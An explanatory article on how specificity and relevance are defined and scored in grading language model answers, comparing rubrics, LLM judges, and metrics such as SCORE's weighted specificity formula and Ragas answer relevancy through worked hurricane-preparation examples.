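# Specificity and relevance as separate measures of language model answers

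## What do specificity and relevance mean when an answer is graded?

Specificity and relevance are two of the criteria that people and programs use to grade language models' answers. Most questions people ask these models have no single right answer, so graders use a rubric (a written list of criteria, usually with a scale for each) instead of an answer key. The grader is often itself a language model, which reads the question, the answer and the rubric and returns a score. These model graders, also called LLM judges or autoraters, cost far less than a panel of experts.

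Roughly, specificity is how detailed an answer's claims are, and relevance is whether the answer addresses the question. Truth is distinct from both, but published scales often don't separate the three.

The four invented answers below respond to the question "How should a water utility in Miami prepare for hurricanes?" The question resembles those in *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,412 generated question-and-answer pairs about natural hazards and infrastructure and includes Miami-Dade County among its hurricane locations.

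| Name | Answer | Specific? | On the question? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June answer | Run every backup generator at the treatment plants under full load, and fill its fuel tank, before the Atlantic hurricane season opens on 1 June. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generic answer | Plan ahead, protect important equipment and keep customers informed. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew answer | Hurricane Andrew struck southern Miami-Dade County on 24 August 1992 as a Category 5 storm. | Yes | No | Yes |
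| September answer | Run every backup generator at the treatment plants under full load, and fill its fuel tank, before the Atlantic hurricane season opens on 1 September. | Yes | Yes | No |

Specificity is how much an answer narrows down the possibilities. An engineer who reads the June answer knows which machines to test, how hard to run them and by what day. The generic answer leaves nearly everything open, and a bakery in Oslo could follow the same advice. Two statements are easiest to compare when one entails the other. "The season opens on 1 June" entails "the season opens in June", but not the reverse, so the first is more specific. When details are unrelated, there is no general rule for whether, for example, a date narrows things down more than a place does, so a grader needs a list of the details that matter.

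Shomee and colleagues use a list of four details: hazard type, location, timeline and intensity. The Andrew answer supplies all four, while the June answer supplies only a hazard and a date, because generators and fuel tanks aren't on the list. Any such list depends on a judgement about what the person asking needs to know, so the measure of specificity includes some relevance even before anyone grades an answer.

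Topical relevance is the degree to which an answer is about what the question asks, whether or not the answer is detailed or true. The Andrew answer is more relevant than a soup recipe because it shares a city and a kind of storm with the question, but it contains nothing about preparing. Such shared words can make an automatic relevance score too high, so Shomee and colleagues mask the domain words in an answer before they score its relevance.

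An answer is correct if what it asserts is true. The June and September answers differ in one word and are equally specific and relevant, but a utility that trusted the September answer could leave its generators untested for the first three months of the season. A date is easy to check, but advice such as "run it under full load" is harder because it isn't true or false in the same way. A grader can only ask whether good evidence supports the advice or competent engineers would agree with it.

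To check an answer piece by piece, graders split it into atomic claims, short standalone statements that each carry one piece of information. The September answer contains roughly three: the utility should run its generators under full load, it should fill the tanks, and the season opens on 1 September. Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that evidence supports, which here is two out of three if the evidence backs the advice. The generic answer would probably score three out of three, since nobody would dispute any of it. Shomee and colleagues complain that existing measures of factuality test whether sources broadly support an answer, but not whether the answer includes the critical details.

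An answer can be specific, relevant and correct but still incomplete. The June answer is one example, because it leaves out treatment chemicals, staffing and pipe repairs. Coverage, also known as recall, is the share of the needed information that an answer contains. To measure it, someone must first list the information required to answer the question. Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) did this for questions about historical people in *Towards Verifiable Generation*. They gave each question a "minimum knowledge set", the smallest set of facts required to answer it, which averaged 6.8 facts. Annotators who checked a sample of 50 entries judged 84% of the listed facts necessary when the question had a detailed wording, but only 73% when it had a natural, general one. Li and colleagues concluded that such a set is hard to define unless the question is very specific. The Miami question is not very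 specific, so any coverage score for it will depend a good deal on who writes the list.

Length is the easiest of these properties to measure and the easiest to mistake for the others. The generic answer could fill a page without becoming more specific. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) separates length from level of detail when it sorts graders' reasons for preferring one answer to another. It classes length, style, tone and clarity as surface-level criteria, and level of detail, relevance, correctness and completeness as content criteria. It mixes length and detail once, though. Users state their preferred length and preferred level of detail separately, but the lowest setting for detail is "One-sentence answer", which is a length.

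### Older roots in conversation and document search

The philosopher Paul Grice had already drawn most of these distinctions in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which treated talk as a cooperative effort and grouped what speakers expect of one another under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Under Quality, they should try to say what is true, which means not saying what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant." Manner covers how people say things, including clarity and brevity. Grice illustrates Quantity with a person mending a car who needs four screws and does not want two or six, and Relation with a person mixing a cake who does not want to be handed a good book.

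The generic answer violates Grice's first maxim of quantity, and the Andrew answer violates his maxim of relation. The September answer violates a maxim less clearly. Grice's two specific maxims of quality concern what a speaker believes and has evidence for, so someone misled by a faulty almanac could give the September answer in good faith without violating either. The answer would still be false, because correctness in grading is a property of the text and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

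Grice's maxim of quantity differs slightly from specificity, because the phrase "as is required" ties the amount of information to a purpose. Specificity alone has no right level, since an answer that names a day could always name the hour too. Grice doubted whether the rule against saying too much was needed, since a rule about relevance might have the same effect. If specificity only means narrowing things down, a grader would score an answer full of unwanted detail as highly specific and mark it down for relevance.

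Grice also saw that the maxims can conflict. A asks where a friend lives, hoping to visit, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than A needs, so A infers that B does not know the town and would rather be vague than guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes speakers as commonly having to choose between saying too little and saying something without enough evidence. A vague answer from a language model is weaker evidence of ignorance. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that models default to generic replies when a question leaves out its context, so the vagueness may reflect the missing context more than a gap in what the model could have supplied.

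Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, draw a distinction that Grice's single maxim of relation leaves out. According to *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), William Cooper separated topical relevance from utility in 1971. Topical relevance, or "aboutness", is a match of subject between a query and a document. Utility is how useful the information is to the person who searched, which depends on their situation and task. The June answer has no utility for an engineer who tested the generators and filled the tanks yesterday, though its subject still matches the question. The Andrew answer might be just what a manager needs to argue for a storm budget.

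Topical relevance became the usual target for search systems largely because it is easier to label than usefulness. *Beyond Relevance* describes how search engines used clicks and reading time as signs of usefulness because nobody could observe it directly. The case for measuring usefulness is that it tracks what people care about. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) cites earlier work in which a framework based on usefulness predicted users' satisfaction better than one based on relevance. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (2025) also calls relevance insufficient on its own, because usefulness more directly reflects whether people reach their goals.

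To judge whether an answer is useful, a grader must know something about the person asking. For example, the useful answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for someone with hypertension than for most people. Malaviya and colleagues classified 3,580 queries from five benchmark collections and found that about 76% were open-ended, meaning that many different detailed answers would be acceptable. When they gave graders context about the user, as follow-up questions with answers, agreement between graders rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. This suggests that graders can judge usefulness when the question comes with such context. Without that context, asking about topical relevance is safer.

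In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first fetches documents, and a language model then reads them to produce an answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that a document is useful in this setting to the extent that it improves the model's answer, and that a document can match the topic and still fail to help. "Relevance" in this literature may therefore describe either a fetched document or the finished answer. Several of the best-known relevance scales were written for documents.

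### What published grading instructions ask for

Rubrics use "relevance" and "specificity" for quite different mixtures of these properties. The marks below are interpretations of how each rubric's wording would apply to the four Miami answers. No one has tested them in an experiment.

Malaviya and colleagues gave a model grader a five-point scale named "relevance". The top mark goes to a response that fully addresses the query and context "with thorough and useful information", and the middle mark to one that offers something useful but lacks thoroughness or depth. The scale therefore measures usefulness and completeness. The June answer, which gives one sound step out of many, would score near the middle, and the generic answer perhaps a point lower because it lacks depth, although both are entirely on topic. The Andrew answer would get the bottom mark. The scale has no criterion for truth,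 so the September answer would tie with the June answer unless the grader knew the date and counted the error as unhelpful. The scale is reasonable for seeing how well a default answer suits different kinds of user, which was their purpose, but it would mislead as a measure of topical relevance.

Li and colleagues' 2023 "relevance" scale, adapted from an earlier set of prompts called G-Eval, also runs from 1 to 5. The grader checks that the answer responds directly, contains no irrelevant information, "fully answers the question" and has no redundancies, so the score covers both coverage and brevity. The June answer loses marks because it deals only with generators. The generic answer touches on equipment, planning and customers in nine words without going off topic, and a grader might well place it above the June answer. The Andrew answer does badly. The September answer again scores the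 same as the June answer, but this scale leaves out truth deliberately, because the same rubric has a separate criterion, "consistency", for agreement with the knowledge supplied to the grader.

The same addition can raise an answer's score on one relevance scale and lower it on the other. Suppose a model gives the June answer and then adds the sentence about Hurricane Andrew. The wording of the 2024 scale doesn't penalise the addition, and some graders would take it for thoroughness. On the 2023 scale, it is irrelevant information and lowers the score.

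Scales for grading search results also mix specificity with relevance. *LLMJudge* (2024) has four levels, from 0 for a passage unrelated to the query to 3 for one that is dedicated to it and "contains the exact answer". A passage whose answer is unclear, or buried in extraneous information, gets a 2. The word "exact" makes specificity part of the relevance scale, so the generic answer would probably drop to 2 for vagueness alone. The Andrew answer fits level 1, which is for passages that are related to the query but don't answer it. The September answer could get a 3, because an answer can be exact without being true.

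*Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) reproduces a prompt that reserves its top mark for a passage that "solely and fully addresses the query" and tells the grader to assess the passage's trustworthiness before deciding the relevance score. A grader who distrusted the September answer could therefore mark it as less relevant, and someone reading the score couldn't tell whether the answer was false or off-topic. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) starts better, with a separate mark from 0 to 3 for each of several criteria. But a second prompt then merges the marks into one relevance label, and its top level again requires the exact answer.

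Measures of specificity have similar problems. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) studies the arguments that models give about moral dilemmas and contested public questions. One of its prompts rates an argument's specificity from 1 to 5 based on clarity, detail and context. Grice classes clarity under manner, and Malaviya and colleagues treat it as a surface-level criterion. Including clarity helps the generic answer, which is easy to understand and might get a 2 when its level of detail merits a 1. The June answer would score lower if someone rewrote it in tangled prose, even with every detail intact. The Andrew answer would score well despite being beside the point, because the grader sees the argument without the question. The September answer would score as well as the June answer.

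Nair and Wang also use a second definition of specificity, the depth of an argument's structure, which is the length of the longest chain from its most general statement down through the points that support it. The Andrew answer is a single assertion with no supporting points, so it would score near the bottom on depth, even though it would score near the top on detail, which is also called "specificity".

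*SCORE* mixes specificity with evidence. A model grader checks each atomic claim for the four kinds of detail and marks each kind "yes" only if the claim contains it and the retrieved documents support it. The grader marks "no" if the documents contradict the detail or fail to support it, and "n/a" if the claim does not mention it. The September answer would get a "no" for its date, which seems right. But the June answer would also get a "no" if the documents happened to contain no date for the season, though that would not make the answer any less specific. The generic answer would get "n/a" for all four.

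Graders in that study disagreed on this point. One answer described impacts over the "next 30–50 years", a range that the retrieved sources did not contain. The human annotators marked the timeline "yes" because the answer gave one. GPT-4o marked it "n/a" because it judged the phrase too vague to count as a timeline, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, marked it "no" because the sources did not confirm the range. Each verdict is defensible on some reading of the word "specific". A rubric could avoid this problem by scoring separately whether the answer gives a time and whether the sources support it.

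## How is each of them turned into a score?

The "30–50 years" that the graders disagreed about came from the prompt. Shomee and colleagues give the answering model a profile of an invented user, including a planning horizon, and tell it to take the whole profile into account. Here the horizon was 30 to 50 years, and the model repeated it.

Each profile combines one of 40 professions, from bridge inspector to network security engineer, with a place, a planning horizon and a type of concern. A program picks one of seven hazards (cold wave, heat wave, coastal flooding, ice storm, hurricane, drought or wildfire), then a US county prone to it, then the rest at random, and inserts them into a question template. Each template is for a question about facts, recommendations, or how damage in one sector affects another. Random selection produces a wide range of questions with little effort, but some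 are odd, such as one about how ice storms affect coastal protection in Richland, South Carolina, an inland county.

A search system then fetches five abstracts from about 600,000 climate-related records, and a model uses them to write an answer as a numbered list. Nobody writes a reference answer, so the scores are based on the question, the answer and the abstracts, and poor abstracts lead to poor scores. For the Richland question, the search returned one abstract on coastal hazards in Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic, and another on Hurricane Irene's damage in North Carolina. Abstracts like these would provide little support for a true and useful fact about Richland.

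### Specificity as support for four kinds of detail

To score specificity, a model splits the answer into atomic claims and extracts every explicit mention of a hazard type, location, timeline or intensity. Three model graders compare each claim with the abstracts and label each kind of detail "yes", "no" or "n/a", and the majority label stands. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. The next step averages each kind of detail over the claims that mention it, ignoring every "n/a". A weighted average then combines the four results:

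Specificity = (0.6 × hazard + 0.2 × location + 0.1 × timeline + 0.1 × intensity) ÷ (sum of the weights used)

If the answer never mentions one of the four, its term disappears from the top of the fraction and its weight from the bottom.

Suppose an answer to the Miami question makes the four claims below, and the abstracts discuss hurricanes and Florida but not Georgia or a 30-year horizon.

| Claim | Hazard | Location | Timeline | Intensity |
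|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes can cut the power to a treatment plant. | yes | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Hurricanes have flooded pumping stations in Florida. | yes | yes | n/a | n/a |
| Hurricanes have contaminated wells in Georgia. | yes | no | n/a | n/a |
| Utilities should plan for hurricanes over the next 30 years. | yes | n/a | no | n/a |
| **Average** | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | n/a |

The numerator is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.7. The denominator is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9, because intensity is excluded, so the answer scores 0.78. If the answer had stopped after its first claim, it would have received a perfect specificity score of 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.0, even though it gave no place, date or strength.

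The formula therefore measures how well the abstracts support an answer's details, rather than how many it states. In effect, it is factual precision restricted to four kinds of detail. Once an answer scores 1.0, another supported detail cannot raise the score and an unsupported one will lower it, so the safest way to score well is to name only the hazard. If the abstracts mentioned hurricanes but not the opening date of the season, the June answer would score 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86, and without the date it would score 1.0. The generic answer has no score, because every label is "n/a" and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

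Shomee and colleagues had a sensible reason for ignoring "n/a" labels. A claim about fuel tanks shouldn't lose marks for lacking a wind speed, and averaging over every claim would push intensity towards zero in almost any answer. But that only justifies ignoring the label within each kind of detail. The final step could still divide by the full weight of 1.0. The four-claim answer would then score 0.70 and the one-claim answer 0.60, which reverses their order. However, this version would treat a missing timeline as harshly as an unsupported one, even when the question doesn't call for a timeline. It would be clearer to report separately how many of the four kinds of detail the answer mentions (three against one here) and how well the evidence supports them. Shomee and colleagues have published their questions, answers and specificity results, so other researchers could test how much the choice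 matters.

Hazard and location get the largest weights because they tie a claim to a real-world risk. But the question has usually named the hazard already, so an answer can score on hazard by repeating the word "hurricane", even though this makes the answer no more specific.

The labels also don't record how fine a detail is. "Florida" and "Miami-Dade County" can both get a "yes". The grading prompt allows any match at state level, so an abstract about Jacksonville, at the other end of Florida, can verify a claim about Miami. According to the instructions for human annotators, matches at county or city level are too difficult to assess. A stricter rule would probably change many labels to "no" just because the abstract didn't name the county.

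Errors can also enter earlier, when an answer is split into claims and a sentence loses its context. If an answer describes a hurricane and then adds "The pumps failed within hours", the grader may see the second claim without any mention of the hazard. The vote among three graders doesn't fix this, because all three read the same claim. The vote may not fix many other errors either. The published results list one grading model at a time, which suggests that the three graders are three runs of the same model and would tend to share its misreadings. The formula also has no rule for cases where the graders return three different labels.

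### Relevance as a guess at the question

Shomee and colleagues adapted their relevance score from Ragas, an open-source toolkit for testing retrieval-augmented generation. According to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the idea is that if an answer addresses a question properly, someone who sees only the answer should be able to work out the question.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, turned this into a calculation. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. An embedding model then converts each of them, and the original question, into a long list of numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow, with texts of similar meaning pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows: it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The relevance score is the average similarity between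 the original question *q* and the *n* generated questions *q*₁ to *q*ₙ:

Relevance = (1/*n*) × [sim(*q*, *q*₁) + … + sim(*q*, *q*ₙ)]

Ragas generates three questions by default, and SCORE generates five. If three generated questions have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the original, the answer scores 0.8.

The toolkit's documentation gives the example "Where is France and what is its capital?" Given the answer "France is in western Europe", a model generates questions about location only. These resemble only half of the original question, so the score falls. If the answer also says that Paris is the capital, the model can reconstruct the whole question.

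These scores are not percentages. In another example from Ragas, someone asks when the first Super Bowl was, and the answer gives the exact date. That answer is fully relevant but scores 0.917, presumably because the generated questions used slightly different words. The bottom of the scale can also be misleading. BAAI, a Beijing research institute that publishes embedding models, warns in *bge-reranker-base* that similarities from one version of its models mostly fell between 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 did not mean that two sentences were similar, and only the order of the scores was informative.

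The method ignores truth by design. The June and September answers would lead to practically the same questions. Es and colleagues intended it to penalise incomplete and redundant answers, so their "relevance" includes some coverage and brevity. They tested it on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one, and two people chose the more relevant answer. The Ragas score matched their choice 78% of the time, compared with 52% when ChatGPT gave marks from 0 to 10 and 40% when it chose between the answers directly. Since the weaker answers were all deliberately incomplete, the test provides little evidence about whether the method catches padding or a change of subject.

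*ARES* (2023) later used a separate judge model for each property it measured, and was on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate than Ragas on answer relevance.

#### What the generated questions can miss

A good, narrow answer to a broad question can get a lower relevance score because its specific details make the generated questions less similar to the original. From the June answer, a model might generate "When should a utility test the generators at its treatment plants?" The answer is entirely on topic, but this question is much narrower than "How should a water utility in Miami prepare for hurricanes?", so the similarity is lower.

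An answer can also reveal the question by restating it. If the generic answer began "A Miami water utility can prepare for hurricanes in several ways", a model could reconstruct the question from that sentence alone. Answers in the SCORE dataset do something similar. The answer to the Richland question opens by repeating the county, the ice storms, the coastal protection and the building systems before giving any new information. An answer like this could get a high relevance score for its introduction alone.

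Non-answers need a special rule, because "I don't know how Miami should prepare for hurricanes" also contains the question. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which documents a reimplementation of the Ragas metric, describes one such rule. Each time the model generates a question from the answer, it also flags whether the answer is noncommittal. If it flags the answer as noncommittal every time, the score becomes 0.

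Comparing embeddings introduces other errors. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. "Which chemicals should a plant store before a hurricane?" and "Which chemicals should a plant not store before a hurricane?" share a topic and nearly all their words, so they may get a high similarity score even though an answer to one would be dangerous as an answer to the other.

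Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 of them on phrases such as "2.5 metres". Two widely used models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because the first pair look more alike as text. The 24 models averaged 68% accuracy at picking which of two quantities was nearer to a third, where guessing would give 50%. The tests used bare measurements, and a full question gives an embedding model more context. Even so, a relevance score could easily fail to reflect that an answer is about a one-metre storm surge when the question was about a five-metre one.

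#### Masking the domain words

Shomee and colleagues have a model mask an answer's domain words with placeholders before it generates the questions. For example, "electrical grid" becomes "[INFRASTRUCTURE]", and other placeholders cover hazards, professions and concerns such as "maintenance strategies". The generated questions then have to resemble the original question in meaning and not just in vocabulary.

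The masking prompt doesn't cover places or dates. "Miami-Dade County" stays in the Andrew answer, so masking leaves some of the overlap it should remove. In the Richland answer, masking would hide the ice storms and the coastal protection but leave the county, the state and the planning horizon.

Masking also hides mistakes. If someone asks about hurricanes and the answer gives advice on wildfires, masking replaces both hazards with the same placeholder, so the masked score doesn't show that the answer is about the wrong hazard. The unmasked score probably would. The masked score suits answers already known to be about the right hazard, and it shouldn't replace the unmasked one.

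The scores before and after masking aren't on the same scale. The formula compares questions generated from the masked answer with the original question, which still contains all its domain words. The placeholders probably lower the similarity for good and bad answers alike, so a drop after masking doesn't by itself show that an answer relied on shared vocabulary.

#### Removing one point at a time

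An average over a whole answer doesn't show which parts are relevant. To identify those parts, Shomee and colleagues use a reranker, a model that search engines use to order results. A reranker processes the question and the passage together, while an embedding model processes each text separately. According to BAAI, which made the reranker used here, rerankers are more accurate than embedding models but slower.

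The reranker scores the full answer, then scores it again with one point removed. The drop is that point's contribution:

Contribution of a point = score of the full answer − score without that point

Suppose an answer contains the advice about generators and the sentence about Hurricane Andrew, and the reranker gives it a score of 6.0. The reranker's scores have no fixed range, so 6.0 means nothing on its own. If the answer scores 4.5 without the advice and 6.3 without the sentence about Andrew, their contributions are 1.5 and −0.3. The negative number means the answer looks more relevant without the sentence about Andrew. The last step sorts the points by contribution, largest first.

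This procedure undervalues repeated advice. If two points both recommend testing the generators, removing either one hardly changes the score because the other remains. Both therefore look nearly worthless, even though removing both might lower the score a lot.

Long answers are also a problem because BAAI's sample code cuts the input off after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). With that setting, a point beyond the limit would get a contribution of zero however useful it was, because removing it wouldn't change the reranker's input. Removing an early point would bring later text within the limit, so the change in score would reflect both the point removed and the text added.

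Sorting by contribution changed the order of points in 1,393 of GPT-4o's 1,412 answers and in 1,397 of Gemini 2.5's. Shomee and colleagues take the frequent reordering as a sign that the reranker weighs the points meaningfully. The counts can't support this, because shuffling a five-point answer at random would change its order 119 times out of 120, or about 1,400 times in 1,412. To show that the new order is better, they would need people to compare the two versions.

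#### Checking a relevance score against people

The usual check on an automatic score is whether it rises and falls with human ratings. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, did this for metrics from Ragas and three other toolkits, using one system's answers to 96 questions about a telecoms business, and identified a flaw in the method. Because easy questions tend to get good answers, a metric that only detected easy questions would agree with human ratings to some extent. But it would give every system the same score, so it couldn't be used to choose between them.

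Brabant recommends including at least two systems that answer the same questions. The Wikipedia test of Ragas avoids the problem with testing a single system because it compares two answers to each question. A low correlation is informative even with a single system, since a metric that doesn't follow the human ratings at all can't be measuring what people rated.

### Two other ways to measure specificity

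SCORE checks whether the sources support a detail but doesn't measure how fine the detail is. An older test and a newer formula address this directly.

*Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called S-TEST. It gives a model a sentence with a blank, such as "Toronto is located in ___", and two true ways to fill it, such as "Ontario" and "Canada". The score is the share of pairs for which the model gives the more specific answer a higher probability, so 0.5 means no preference. The pairs come from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database. Toronto is in Ontario and Ontario is in Canada, so Toronto is in Canada, and "Ontario" is the more specific answer because it comes earlier in the chain.

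The test has more than 20,000 pairs covering birthplaces, occupations, locations, categories and parts of things. When people judged a sample of 400, they agreed with the database about which answer was more specific 97% of the time. The models tested were GPT-2 and versions of BERT and RoBERTa, all small and old by current standards. On average, they preferred the more specific answer in 57% to 63% of pairs, but for locations all five fell below 50%, some only slightly. Choosing whichever answer is rarer in Wikipedia picked the more specific one for 95% of locations but only about half the time for occupations, categories and parts, so rarity is a poor general sign of specificity.

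Because both answers in a pair are true, S-TEST separates specificity from correctness better than SCORE does. But it measures a model's tendency to be specific, not the specificity of a particular answer. It also requires single-word answers that form a clear chain, which rules out most questions people ask a chatbot.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, needed a measure for whole paragraphs, so that they could track how much information survives when a model backs off from uncertain claims. They count how many things a claim could be about. "Alan Turing was born in London" becomes the condition "was born in London", and the measure compares the number of people who meet it with the number of people overall:

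Information = 1 − log(number who fit the claim) ÷ log(number of that type)

The counts come from Wikidata.

| Condition | People who fit | Information |
|---|---|---|
| is a person | 12,352,844 | 0 |
| was born in England | 135,340 | 0.28 |
| was born in London | 20,313 | 0.39 |
| fits exactly one person | 1 | 1 |

The logarithm makes this similar to a guessing game with yes-or-no questions. Finding one person among 12.4 million takes about 23.6 questions if each answer halves the number of candidates. Knowing that the person was born in London leaves about 14.3 questions, so the claim saves 9.3, or 39% of the total. "Born in England" saves about 6.5.

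To score a whole answer, Goren and colleagues remove duplicate claims and add up the scores of the rest. Adding a detail can therefore raise the total, unlike in SCORE. But the formula scores each claim separately, so information shared by two claims can be counted twice. If an answer says that someone was born in London and went to primary school there, the second fact narrows down the possibilities less than its score suggests.

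The calculation treats everyone in the database as equally likely to be the subject, which Goren and colleagues call a simplification. It also depends on what Wikidata contains. If the entry for someone born in London lacks a birthplace, that person is included in the total but not in the number born in London, which makes the claim that someone was born there look more informative than it is. Goren and colleagues compared the counts with web research and human judgement, and concluded that the measure suited their experiments but was not a universal definition.

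If "Florida" replaced "Miami-Dade County" in an answer, SCORE's location label could stay at "yes", but the entity count would show a loss of information because more things fit the broader claim. S-TEST couldn't score either answer, but it could test whether a model tends towards one level of detail.

Counting entities doesn't test whether a claim is true. "Alan Turing was born in Paris" is false but still gets a score from the number of people born in Paris, so Goren and colleagues check each claim separately against Wikipedia. The method also works only for claims that describe a countable set of things. "Run every backup generator under full load" is an instruction and doesn't narrow down any set of entities in Wikidata. Much of a useful answer to the Miami question would be instructions like this one, which the formula can't score.

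## When does an answer score well on one and badly on the other?

The generic answer and the Andrew answer are invented examples, the first relevant but vague and the second detailed but off the question. Finding out whether real answers split the same way requires scoring the same answers for both properties, as Shomee and colleagues did for two models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered the 1,412 hazard questions. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B then graded the answers, so GPT-4o graded its own as well as Gemini's.

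The study's specificity averages below come from Wizwand's online table of benchmark results, *RAG Question Answering on SCORE domain-specific hazard response dataset (test)*. The other figures come directly from SCORE. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, which show how far individual answers typically lie from the average.

| Score | Grader | GPT-4o's answers | Gemini 2.5's answers |
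|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Specificity | Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Relevance | GPT-4o | 0.69 (0.11) | 0.68 (0.10) |
| Relevance | Qwen3-8B | 0.73 (0.18) | 0.83 (0.11) |
| Relevance | BAAI's reranker | 6.69 | 7.08 |

GPT-4o's answers scored higher on specificity than Gemini's, whether GPT-4o or Qwen graded them. The lead was wider when Qwen graded, so it can't be explained by GPT-4o favouring its own answers. On relevance, the two models were level when GPT-4o graded, but Gemini scored higher when Qwen graded and on the reranker. Shomee and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between detailed, precise information and broadly relevant but more generic answers.

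Gemini's lead over GPT-4o under Qwen is too large to be chance. With 1,412 answers from each model, the margin of error on the difference is only about 0.01. The scores of individual answers still overlap a lot. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Gemini answer would score higher than a randomly chosen GPT-4o answer about two times in three.

A bigger problem is that the lead depends on the grader. The grader only masks the answer and generates the questions here, yet Gemini's answers averaged 0.68 with GPT-4o as the grader and 0.83 with Qwen. That 0.15 gap is larger than any gap between the two models' answers under a single grader. Qwen may have masked fewer words or written questions that sounded more like SCORE's templates, and reading a sample of its questions would probably show which. The reranker avoids this problem because it scores every answer the same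 way, but its scale has no fixed range and SCORE reports no spread for its scores, so it is hard to say whether a lead of 0.39 is large.

### Does a higher specificity score mean more detail?

SCORE's formula measures how well the abstracts support an answer's details, so GPT-4o's lead doesn't mean it gave more details. If Gemini's answers had named only the hazard, the formula should have favoured them. Gemini may have lost marks for adding places, dates or extra hazards that the abstracts didn't cover, which would make its answers more specific than GPT-4o's.

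Unsupported hazards probably account for many of the lost marks, because hazard carries 0.6 of the total weight of 1.0. If the abstracts support every hazard an answer mentions, the answer scores at least 0.60, even when all its places, dates and intensities fail. It can score lower only if it mentions an unsupported hazard or no hazard at all, and the second is unlikely when the question names one. Three of the four averages are below 0.60, so unsupported hazards must have been common. In their error analysis, Shomee and colleagues describe answers that discuss ice storms, storm surge and sea level rise together. Such an answer is more detailed than one that discusses only ice storms, but it has more chances to lose marks.

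### What happens when the question changes

A test that doesn't use the specificity formula gives better evidence that Gemini's answers were generic. Shomee and colleagues changed the hazard in a question, the location, or both. They then reran the whole process, including the search, and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one. High similarity is a bad sign, because advice about drought should differ from advice about hurricanes. Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, and Shomee and colleagues think this probably reflects a tendency towards generic answers that still apply when critical details change.

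A second test makes this reading more plausible. When the researchers only reworded the question, Gemini's old and new answers had a similarity of 0.86 to 0.87, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.89. If Gemini's answers all looked alike because of a fixed layout or a stock opening, they should have been more similar than GPT-4o's in this test too.

However, low similarity between answers doesn't guarantee useful detail. A model could lower similarity by replacing "Miami-Dade County" with "Charleston County" without changing the advice. Some advice should also stay the same, since a utility in either county should test its generators before hurricane season. A new hazard should change an answer much more than a new county does, so separate results for the two would help.

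GPT-4o may also have relied more on the abstracts than Gemini did. A model that follows the abstracts closely will state more details that they support, which raises its specificity score. Its answers will also change more when a new question brings in new abstracts, and they will stray from the question when the abstracts match it poorly. This would explain much the same pattern even if Gemini's answers were not vague.

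SCORE contains some evidence for this explanation. Shomee and colleagues removed one claim at a time from the retrieved material and used small open models to estimate how much less probable the answer became. Removing a claim lowered the estimated probability by 1.6% to 1.7% on average for GPT-4o's answers and by 1.3% to 1.4% for Gemini's. The difference is small, and the estimates come from the open models rather than the two that wrote the answers. A more direct test would give both models well-matched abstracts for some questions and poorly matched ones for others, then check whether poor matches lower GPT-4o's relevance more than Gemini's.

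SCORE therefore establishes that the two models' averages differ as the table shows, but the cause is unknown. Both models are also much weaker than current ones. These averages can't show whether the same answers score high on one measure and low on the other, because that requires both scores for each answer.

### Answers that people rated for both

*SubjECTive-QA* (Pardawala, Sukhani and colleagues, 2024) contains such ratings for answers given by people. Its 2,747 question-and-answer pairs come from 120 earnings calls held between 2007 and 2021, in which company executives take questions from financial analysts. Three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 2 on six features, including "Specific" and "Relevant". The final rating for each feature was the one most annotators chose, or 1 if all three disagreed. These ratings don't depend on embeddings or retrieved abstracts, so they avoid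 the main weaknesses of SCORE's scores.

About 90% of the answers got the top mark for relevance, and about a fifth got the bottom mark for specificity. Only about 10% of all answers missed the top mark for relevance, so they could make up at most half of those with the bottom mark for specificity. At least the other half, roughly 270 answers, must have combined the top mark for relevance with the bottom mark for specificity.

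An answer can also score higher for specificity than for relevance, at least by a small margin. On a 2011 call, an analyst asked what was happening in Europe and why sales in Asia-Pacific were so good. The executive's reply included the US share of revenue (54%) and a European growth rate (12%). It scored 2 for specificity but only 1 for relevance, because it answered some parts of the question well and missed others.

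The two definitions overlap somewhat. A relevant answer must address the question "with appropriate details", so detail is part of relevance. In one example, an executive explained falling prices without giving any figures, yet the answer still got a 2 for specificity, partly because it was closely tailored to the question. This overlap should make the two ratings more similar, so definitions that overlapped less would probably reveal more answers that score well on one measure and badly on the other.

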